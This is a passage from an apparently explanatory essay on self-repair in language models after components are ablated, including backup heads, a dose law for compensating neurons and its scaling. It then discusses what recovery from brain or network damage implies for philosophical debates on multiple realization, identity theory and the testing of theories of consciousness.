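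Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that had been opposing the removed head, as in the second row of the table. A few neurons often provided much of it. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 neurons, the most active neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though which neuron did this varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens tested.

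It is unclear why models have this ability, since their heads are not removed in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the running total works like a draft answer, and that many layers correct the errors remaining in it. If an early head fails to copy a name, the signs that a name is needed remain in the total, and a later head can respond to them. This idea is supported by the finding that GPT-2's backup heads began copying names when the researchers gave them the total that the name movers normally read. However, some heads that do basic jobs, such as continuing a repeated sequence, do not seem to have replacements. The researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

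### Layers that correct each other all the time

An ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so each later component still computes the same function, and its output changes only because its input does. The form of that function is an open question. A component might do nothing until a signal disappears, or it might respond in proportion to the signal all the time. A single ablation cannot distinguish these possibilities because it shows the response to only one change in the signal.

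In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in undamaged models from five of seven families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated. This pattern was absent early in training and developed as the models learned.

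The researchers then varied how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received, from none to double the usual amount. The next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion to that amount. When it received none of the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar, which would look like a backup in an ablation experiment. GPT-2 was one of the two model families that did not show the general pattern, so these corrections between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain its backup heads.

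### The dose law

Ahmad and colleagues tested individual components at several strengths of the same signal. They asked four language models, with about 7 to 9 billion weights each, whether simple factual statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. They measured each model's lead, its score for the right verdict minus its score for the wrong one. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they had for the paired statement reduced the lead by 53% to 57%.

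The researchers could also set the core neurons to values between those for the true and false statements. They call the strength of the signal the dose, λ. At a dose of 1, the core neurons have their normal values. At 0, they are halfway between the two, so they carry no information about whether the statement is true. At −1, they have the values for the opposite statement.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the lead. They replaced its value with the one it had for the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how far the lead fell. The contributions followed a straight line:

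E = own + γλ

Here E is the component's contribution, "own" is what it contributes when the core signal is absent, and γ (gamma) is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the signal. The table applies the law to three neurons, using the researchers' fitted values.

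| Neuron | Own | γ | Contribution at dose 1 | At dose 0 | At dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight in Qwen | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Counterweight in Mistral | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Relay in Qwen | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Removing the core signal raises the first neuron's contribution to the right verdict by 1.16, but that contribution is still negative. The Mistral neuron looks more like a true backup, because it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and something useful once the signal is removed. According to the law, though, it was already active in the intact model, where its own contribution and its opposition to the core signal cancelled out.

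Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven hardly responded to the core signal and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's full range, which is good evidence against a sudden switch from idle to active. Beyond −1, the responses usually levelled off, so the law holds only within the signal's normal range.

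The 52-to-16 split may not be typical of language models, because the researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". A different selection might contain more relays or more components that don't follow the law.

They also tested GPT-2 small on the name task. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Much of the original "backup" was therefore probably a response that was already present, though the other three heads remain unexplained.

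Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda had found. The results are compatible because reversing a signal does not shrink the running total the way deleting a head often does.

### Why the same ablation can have opposite effects

The dose law also shows that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so the neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past 2. For the true statement, this produces a strong signal that it is false, a dose of −2. For the false statement, the same change strengthens the correct signal to a dose of 2.

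Replacing the value with its average over equal numbers of true and false statements gives a dose of zero overall, but the dose can vary widely between individual pairs of statements. A compensating component that responds consistently to the dose would therefore appear to compensate a lot in one sentence and very little in another. This may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

### What a small drop can hide

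In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of self-repair on the name task. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the lost score. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the right name less than before, and 0.51 came from the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. Most of the remainder came from normalisation.

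Reduced suppression by known suppressing heads therefore accounted for only a third of the repair. This does not contradict the dose law, because the 0.51 may include counterweights that Gupta and colleagues did not classify as suppressing heads. Testing this would have required varying the dose, which they did not do.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed name-copying heads from Pythia models and prevented compensation by holding other heads at their normal outputs. The table shows the smallest and largest of these models, with 410 million and 12 billion weights. A negative drop means the right name's lead increased.

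| | 410 million | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop when the model could compensate | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Drop with selected backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Drop with backup and suppressing heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The removed heads had been contributing 0.80 points in the small model, and nearly all of this was lost when the other heads could not respond. An ordinary ablation, which lets the other heads respond, would suggest that the removed heads were useless or even slightly harmful. A small drop after an ablation therefore does not show that a component was unimportant in the intact model. The animal experiments misled in the opposite direction, because briefly silencing a brain area made it seem to store a skill that it did not.

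A preserved output also does not show that anything was reorganised. By Makin and Krakauer's criteria, reorganisation requires a new computation, and components with fixed weights cannot acquire one. They can only respond to a different input in a way their weights already allowed, which is latent capacity at most. Even "backup" is too strong a term for an opposing component that simply opposes less.

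Ablation is still useful for finding a model's most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when the model partly compensates. Ablation is more likely to mislead when researchers use it to rank components of middling importance, or treat the drop in performance as an exact measure of what a component does.

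Large models may also compensate less than small ones. For a loss of 0.5 points, the smallest Pythia model restored about 0.55 and the largest about 0.12. One reason is that suppressing heads normally lowered the right name's lead by about 1.1 points in the smallest model but 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to remove. The largest model had useful backup heads, since holding them at their normal outputs made the damage worse, but changes in other heads may have cancelled out much of the backup heads' help.

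The evidence for this trend comes mainly from one name-copying task. The evidence for the dose law comes from true-or-false verdicts and, in GPT-2, the same name-copying task. None of the models has more than 12 billion weights, and those used to establish the dose law have fewer than 10 billion. Each experiment measured the score of a single next token, whereas a long answer can fail because of one wrong step. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from Llama, its maths score collapsed despite any compensation that took place.

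## What recovery implies for claims that a physical structure is essential

Some philosophers have used recovery from brain damage to argue that mental abilities do not depend on particular brain structures. Their argument has three premises:

- Damage removed or disrupted the structure that performed a function.
- The same function later returned.
- A relevantly different structure now performs it.

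They conclude that the original structure was not essential to the function. Most recoveries leave at least one premise in doubt.

| Case | Was the old structure still out of action? | Did the same function return? | Does a relevantly different structure perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 retrained after corrupted training | No | Yes | No, mostly the same attention heads |
| Finches with muted HVC neurons | Yes | Mostly | Unclear, since the rest of HVC probably kept part of the song |
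| Llama after losing layers | Yes | About 65% of its maths score | Unclear |
| People who had a stroke around birth | Yes | They were learning language for the first time | Mostly mirror-image areas on the right |
| Face-recognition network with its face units off | Yes | Yes | Different units, but perhaps the same computation |

The face-recognition network comes closest to satisfying all three, although it may simply have moved the same computation to new units.

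Researchers also need to choose the test before they look at the recovery, because almost any function "returns" on an easy enough one.

### Which claims a recovery can refute

Even a recovery that satisfies all three premises refutes only some claims that a structure is essential. The system may still have needed the structure at the time of the damage, as Llama needed its deleted layers, or while learning the function, as the rats needed motor cortex.

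The two wider claims are that the structure is essential to every network of a certain design and that it is essential to anything that performs the function. Both claims are universal, so a single full recovery without the structure refutes them.

A recovery tests only whether the lost structure was necessary, so someone who claims that a structure is essential can retreat to a more general claim. EG's excellent language refutes the claim that language requires a left temporal lobe, but not the claims that it requires a temporal lobe, cortex, or living neurons, because EG has all of these.

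### Pain, octopuses and the left hemisphere

In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory, which holds that sensations are brain processes. On this view, "pain" and some description of nervous system activity refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. The usual example is the firing of C-fibres, nerve fibres that carry pain signals. An identity like this cannot have exceptions, because if some water were not H₂O, being water could not be the same thing as being H₂O.

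The identity theory of pain requires one physical state that occurs in all animals that can feel pain, whenever they are in pain and at no other time. Hilary Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. He objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can probably all feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* summarizes his argument: different physical kinds can produce, or "realize", the same mental kind, and a mental kind with several possible realizers can't be identical to any one of them.

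Philosophers distinguish multiple realizability, the claim that different physical structures could perform the same function, from multiple realization, the claim that some actually do. Thought experiments about Martians are relevant to the first claim, while evidence from damaged brains bears directly on the second.

Putnam's alternative was functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain causes distress, crying out and a wish for relief. On this view, any internal state with this role is pain, whatever it is made of.

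In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor extended the case against the identity theory by appealing to the possibility of machine minds, to evolution, which can produce similar abilities in distantly related animals, and to the flexibility of the brain. For flexibility, they cited Lashley's equipotentiality and the movement of language to the right hemisphere after damage to the left. Aizawa and Gillett quote the passage in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*. In it, Block and Fodor admitted that the evidence was not conclusive, because the brain structures that support the same ability might share some neurological property.

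Recovery from brain damage has an advantage over comparisons between species as evidence that a function does not require a particular physical structure. An octopus's pain might differ from a person's, so the two may not share a mental state. A patient who regains a lost ability can take the same test before the damage and after recovery. Ronald Endicott developed this argument in 1993 with detailed evidence of plasticity in individual human brains.

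Recovery is also a problem for a reply that David Lewis gave in 1969. Lewis pointed out that the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. But if a patient's brain realizes an ability differently after a stroke, the identity between the ability and a physical state has to change within one person. Identities that apply to one person for a few months are of little use to a general science of the mind.

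Multiple realization would not by itself make psychology independent of neuroscience, though. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but a vacuum, which has no molecules, can also have a temperature. Physicists still explain both in terms of more basic physics, with a different account for each.

### Steel corkscrews and digital watches

Later critics questioned whether multiple realization happens as often as Putnam supposed. In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro compared two corkscrews that are identical except that one is steel and the other aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, and nothing else about them matters to the job, so Shapiro counts the corkscrews as one realization.

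He then posed a dilemma. If two structures share the properties that matter to a function, they are not different realizations of it. If they share few of those properties, there will be little to say about both except that they perform the function. For instance, all mousetraps can catch mice, but this is not a scientific law.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned these ideas into a test, which they summarise in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization*. Two things are different realizations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

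- One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in one classification are among those that unite them in the other.
- The difference is distinct from ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

A digital watch and a mechanical watch perform the same function in different ways, because both keep time but they differ in the parts that keep it. A difference in minute-hand length between two mechanical watches is ordinary variation, so it doesn't count as a different way of keeping time.

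Polger and Shapiro conclude that the rewired ferrets do not show that different brains can produce the same vision. The ferrets saw worse than normal ones, so the differences in their brains may explain only the differences in their sight. This objection also applies to many patients, since recovered abilities are often weaker than the originals. It applies much less to a network that regains its full score.

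Mazviita Chirimuuta objected in 2018 that the condition about ordinary variation would exclude many cases in which living systems keep a function stable while their parts change. Biologists are interested in this stability, so a test that excludes it may be too strict. Polger and Shapiro allow that multiple realization occurs, but argue that it is too rare to defeat a modest identity theory, in which some mental abilities are identical to neural processes and others are not.

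### Does plasticity reuse what was already there?

Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, address the possibility that Block and Fodor admitted. They require that different realizers share no relevant physical feature, and argue that none of the main kinds of plasticity meets this standard.

Some researchers argue that language activity appears in the right hemisphere after a stroke because the damaged left hemisphere has stopped inhibiting connections that already existed. When activity later returns to the left, they argue, spared tissue has resumed its earlier function. They also cite sighted volunteers who wore blindfolds for several days. The volunteers' visual cortex began to respond to touch tasks such as reading Braille, then stopped almost as soon as the blindfolds came off. Such rapid changes suggest that connections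 between touch and vision were already in place.

Maimon and Hemmo compare the shared feature to temperature. The molecules of a gas can move in many ways and still have the same average kinetic energy. Similarly, a stroke could change many details of a brain and still leave in place the one physical feature that constitutes understanding a sentence.

Maimon and Hemmo's evidence supports latent capacity, but it doesn't establish that the old and new structures work in the same way. Releasing existing connections may explain how the right hemisphere came to take part in language, but not how it then processes a sentence. Maimon and Hemmo leave neuroscientists to identify the feature the structures share, so for now that feature is a prediction. Their standard is also very hard to meet within one brain, because any two pieces of cortex have much in common.

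### Degeneracy and compensating differences

Figdor (2010) argues in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* that neuroscientists already have a concept, degeneracy, that covers real cases of multiple realization. Degeneracy may occur across people or within one person, at one time or over time.

Her main example comes from Cathy Price and Karl Friston. They scanned healthy people doing tasks that depended on meaning, such as naming pictures, and patients who could do the same tasks normally. The patients had lesions in areas that were active in the healthy group, and their scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

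This is better evidence than a partial recovery because the patients performed normally. Still, a scan of activity does not show which activity the task depends on. And if each patient had lost only some of the usual areas, the results do not show that anyone could perform the task with none of them.

Figdor accepts that some degeneracy is not multiple realization. Two kidneys, for example, are duplicates because they do the same job in the same way. Reading is a less clear case, because a person can go from a written word to its sound directly or through its meaning. If these count as two functions, having a separate structure for each is not multiple realization. A cautious researcher would therefore look for different structures that carry out the same strategy. Behavioural compensation does not count under that rule, because the patient has changed strategy.

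Aizawa and Gillett similarly argue that in humans, different neural properties often realize the same psychological property, both between people and within one person. Much of their evidence comes from healthy animals. For example, the arrangement of cells that respond to lines at different angles varies from one macaque to another. Even in adult animals, a small percentage of dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where neurons receive signals, appear or disappear over months.

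Aizawa and Gillett admit that neuroscientists cannot yet link such variations to a particular psychological ability. Polger and Shapiro can therefore reply that this is ordinary variation. They replied this way to another of Aizawa and Gillett's examples, the slightly different light-sensitive pigments of people with normal colour vision. People whose pigments differ also differ in their colour vision.

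In 2013 Aizawa pointed to cases in which a change in one part offsets a change in another, so the function stays exactly the same. The two small networks that compute 2x with different pairs of weights are a simple example, because a larger weight in one place offsets a smaller one in another. The critics cannot say in such cases that a difference in structure merely explains a difference in function, because the outputs are the same.

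Aizawa and Gillett also reject the claim that multiple realization would make neuroscience useless to psychologists. Some critics had used this claim to argue that multiple realization must be rare, since psychologists do learn from neuroscience. But a system's parts must together produce its function, so knowing the function limits what the parts can be. For example, someone who knows that a network computes exclusive-or can rule out a design with a single threshold unit between the inputs and the output, though several other designs remain possible.

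### How the level of description can decide the verdict

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had made multiple realization look common by mixing levels of detail. These philosophers described mental states loosely enough that a human and an octopus both "feel pain", but described brains in so much detail that any two would differ. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that the mismatch disappears when both descriptions are equally detailed.

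The exclusive-or network shows how much depends on this choice, since it could make up for a lost AND unit through direct links from the inputs.

| What the description covers | Original network | Recovered network | Same or different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the four cases | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Same |
| General procedure | Respond to any input, cancel when both are on | Respond to any input, cancel when both are on | Same |
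| Parts that do the cancelling | The AND unit | The direct links | Different |

People may disagree about whether the network recovered its old method or found a new one, because some describe only the general procedure and others describe the parts. Both descriptions are accurate, so more measurements would not settle the disagreement.

Polger and Shapiro's verdicts have varied in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued in 2012 that camera eyes, like those of humans, and the compound eyes of insects were not a case of multiple realization. The eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but respond to different ranges of light when described finely. The same comparison passes the revised test in their 2016 book.

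Figdor doubts that anyone can choose the right level in advance. Neuroscientists classify brain areas by several criteria, including cell types and connections, and two areas may match on one criterion but not another. The choice can still depend on the question. A surgeon deciding whether to remove an area needs to know whether other tissue can do its job, even if that tissue uses the same method. A scientist asking whether there is only one way to understand a sentence needs to compare the steps each tissue carries out. Anyone who claims that recovery revealed a "different structure" should specify the level and explain why they chose it.

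### Does rerouted input change what a person feels?

Recovering a function is different from recovering an experience, or what something is like for the person having it. Two people could sort coloured cards equally well even if red looked different to each of them. A sorting test would therefore show that someone had recovered the function, but it might not detect a change in how red looked to them.

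*Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), by the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, distinguishes two things that can happen to experience when a brain area receives signals from an unusual source. In dominance, the experience keeps the character normally associated with the area. In deference, it takes on the character of the new source.

Their example of dominance was an amputee who feels a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. They assumed that signals from the face had reached the hand's brain area and still produced the feeling of a hand. Their example of deference was blind Braille readers, who use their visual cortex but feel the dots instead of seeing them.

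Hurley and Noë proposed that the outcome depends on how the signals change as a person moves. When a Braille reader's fingers slide across the page, the signals change as touch signals normally do, so the reader experiences touch. An amputee cannot explore anything with the missing hand, so the old association remains.

Later evidence only partly supports this account. Scans before and after amputation showed no sign that the face had taken over the hand area, so the phantom touches may have another cause. The evidence for deference has grown stronger, since magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers, although the pulses might also have affected connected touch areas.

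Patients whose surgeons connected chest nerves to the arm are a clearer example of dominance, because very few of them came to feel touch entirely on the arm. If movement determined where they felt touch, more of them might have made this change, unless they could not use the arm enough.

Maimon and Hemmo think Braille readers raise a problem for their opponents whatever the readers experience. If the readers have visual experiences, they argue, then the same brain activity goes with the same experience, as the identity theory predicts. If they don't, the same activity goes with different experiences, so experience does not depend on the brain alone. But Maimon and Hemmo assume that activity in the same region is the same activity. The visual cortex could process dots and pictures differently, and a scan that shows only which region is active would not show the difference.

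Maimon and Hemmo make a stronger case with the vOICe, a device that turns a camera's picture into sounds. Some trained users who were born blind can make out enough detail to score above the World Health Organization's acuity threshold for blindness. Maimon and Hemmo take the users' behaviour and descriptions as evidence that they have something like vision. The acuity test shows that the users can extract visual information from sound. Only their descriptions bear on whether this feels like seeing, and users born blind have no experience of sight to compare it with.

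### Two networks that give the same reports

Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a more general problem in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). Unlike a recurrent network, a feedforward network passes signals in one direction only. For any fixed number of steps, an engineer can "unfold" a recurrent network into a feedforward one by making a copy of each unit for every step. The two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.

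Integrated information theory starts from features that its supporters consider true of every experience. From these it derives a measure called Φ (phi), which reflects how far a system's parts act on one another as a unified whole. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) explains that, according to the theory, a system's structure of causes and effects fully accounts for the content of its experience. A purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero, so the theory implies that it is not conscious, however well it performs.

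Suppose an unfolded network copies everything a person says and does, including their answer when asked whether they see red. Scientists usually test theories of consciousness by comparing the theories' predictions with what people report. The network's reports are identical to the person's, so no such test could confirm that the person is conscious and the network is not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or beyond scientific testing. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that this is because the physical process said to be responsible for consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

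Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that the argument assumes a functionalist or behaviourist view of what can count as evidence. Supporters of the theory start instead from experience itself, which each person knows directly. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered that first-person experience cannot defend the theory against the argument, because scientists can share what they know of their own experience only by reporting it, and an unfolded copy would produce the same report.

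Supporters could also test the theory on ordinary brains, for example by comparing waking with dreamless sleep, and then trust what it implies about unfamiliar systems. Scientists often extend theories this way, but the support is weak here because a rival theory could fit the same human evidence and imply the opposite about the unfolded network.

Suppose surgeons replace a patient's damaged visual tissue with a feedforward device that produces the same outputs. The patient names colours correctly again and says they look as they always did. Integrated information theory could still imply that the patient's visual experience has changed or disappeared. The recovered behaviour would refute this only if the same behaviour always came with the same experience, which is the point in dispute. Reports from ordinary patients are more reasonable to trust, because their brains remain much like other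 human brains.

### An answer that looks inside the network

Computational functionalists hold that consciousness depends on carrying out the right computation. If inputs and outputs alone define the computation, functionalists have to treat a recurrent network, its unfolded copy and a giant table of stored answers as equivalent. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reject that definition and also compare how changing the internal parts of each system would affect it.

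Their example is a recurrent network with two parts, x and y, that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, x takes y's previous value, and y takes the exclusive-or of x's previous value and the current input. The output is x. The table shows what happens if both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1.

| | Output from the start to step 4 |
|---|---|
| Either network, undisturbed | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
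| Recurrent network with y held at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Unfolded network with y's copy for step 1 set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the recurrent network, the same part serves as y at every step. The unfolded network has a separate copy of y for each step, so if researchers change one copy, the later ones can still respond to new inputs. Researchers would have to hold all the copies at 0 to get the same result. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that the networks' inputs and outputs match, and that a functionalist can still treat the networks as different.

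This gives researchers a way to tell the networks apart, but not a way to test whether the difference affects experience, which Kanai and Ma leave as an open question. Their answer does mean that functionalists don't have to call the two networks equally conscious.

Supporters of integrated information theory argue that an ordinary computer could simulate a conscious system perfectly without sharing its experience, because the computer's chips have a different structure of causes and effects. Kanai and Ma reply that the chips' components may be the wrong units to examine. Under the theory, a system can also be conscious at only one level of description, the one at which it is most unified. If this rule is wrong, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, even if it is not conscious at the level of the chips.

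The choice of level can greatly change the conclusion about whether a system can be conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level they consider critical, from outward behaviour to an organism's relationship with its surroundings. When they applied different assumptions to current language models, the probability that the models can be conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as estimates.

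### Recovery in one material

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's internal causal organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same properties relevant to consciousness, whatever it is made of. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so the conclusion depends on whether that condition is true. If metabolism turns out to be part of what matters, a computer without it would not have the same organisation.

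Recovery experiments can't settle whether a function requires a particular physical material, because the replacement is nearly always made of the same material as the lost part. In a recovering brain, living neurons take over from other living neurons, and in a pruned language model, the remaining weights run on the same kind of chip as before. A cochlear implant replaces living cells with electronics, but only for the step that turns sound into nerve signals, and the patient's brain still does the rest.

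Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives a reason to expect that changing the material of a whole brain would be much harder. Neurons do more than send electrical impulses. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, and gases such as nitric oxide affect brain activity. An artificial neuron that copied only the impulses would leave out these effects. Including them narrows the range of materials that would work, perhaps to materials very similar to those in biological neurons.

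Cao is more optimistic about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, since fewer properties of the brain matter to them. Exclusive-or needs only parts that can switch on and off, and artificial networks already recognise faces without any living cells. These examples are much better evidence that a function doesn't depend on its material than any recovery within one brain or one computer is, because people have built the function in a different material.
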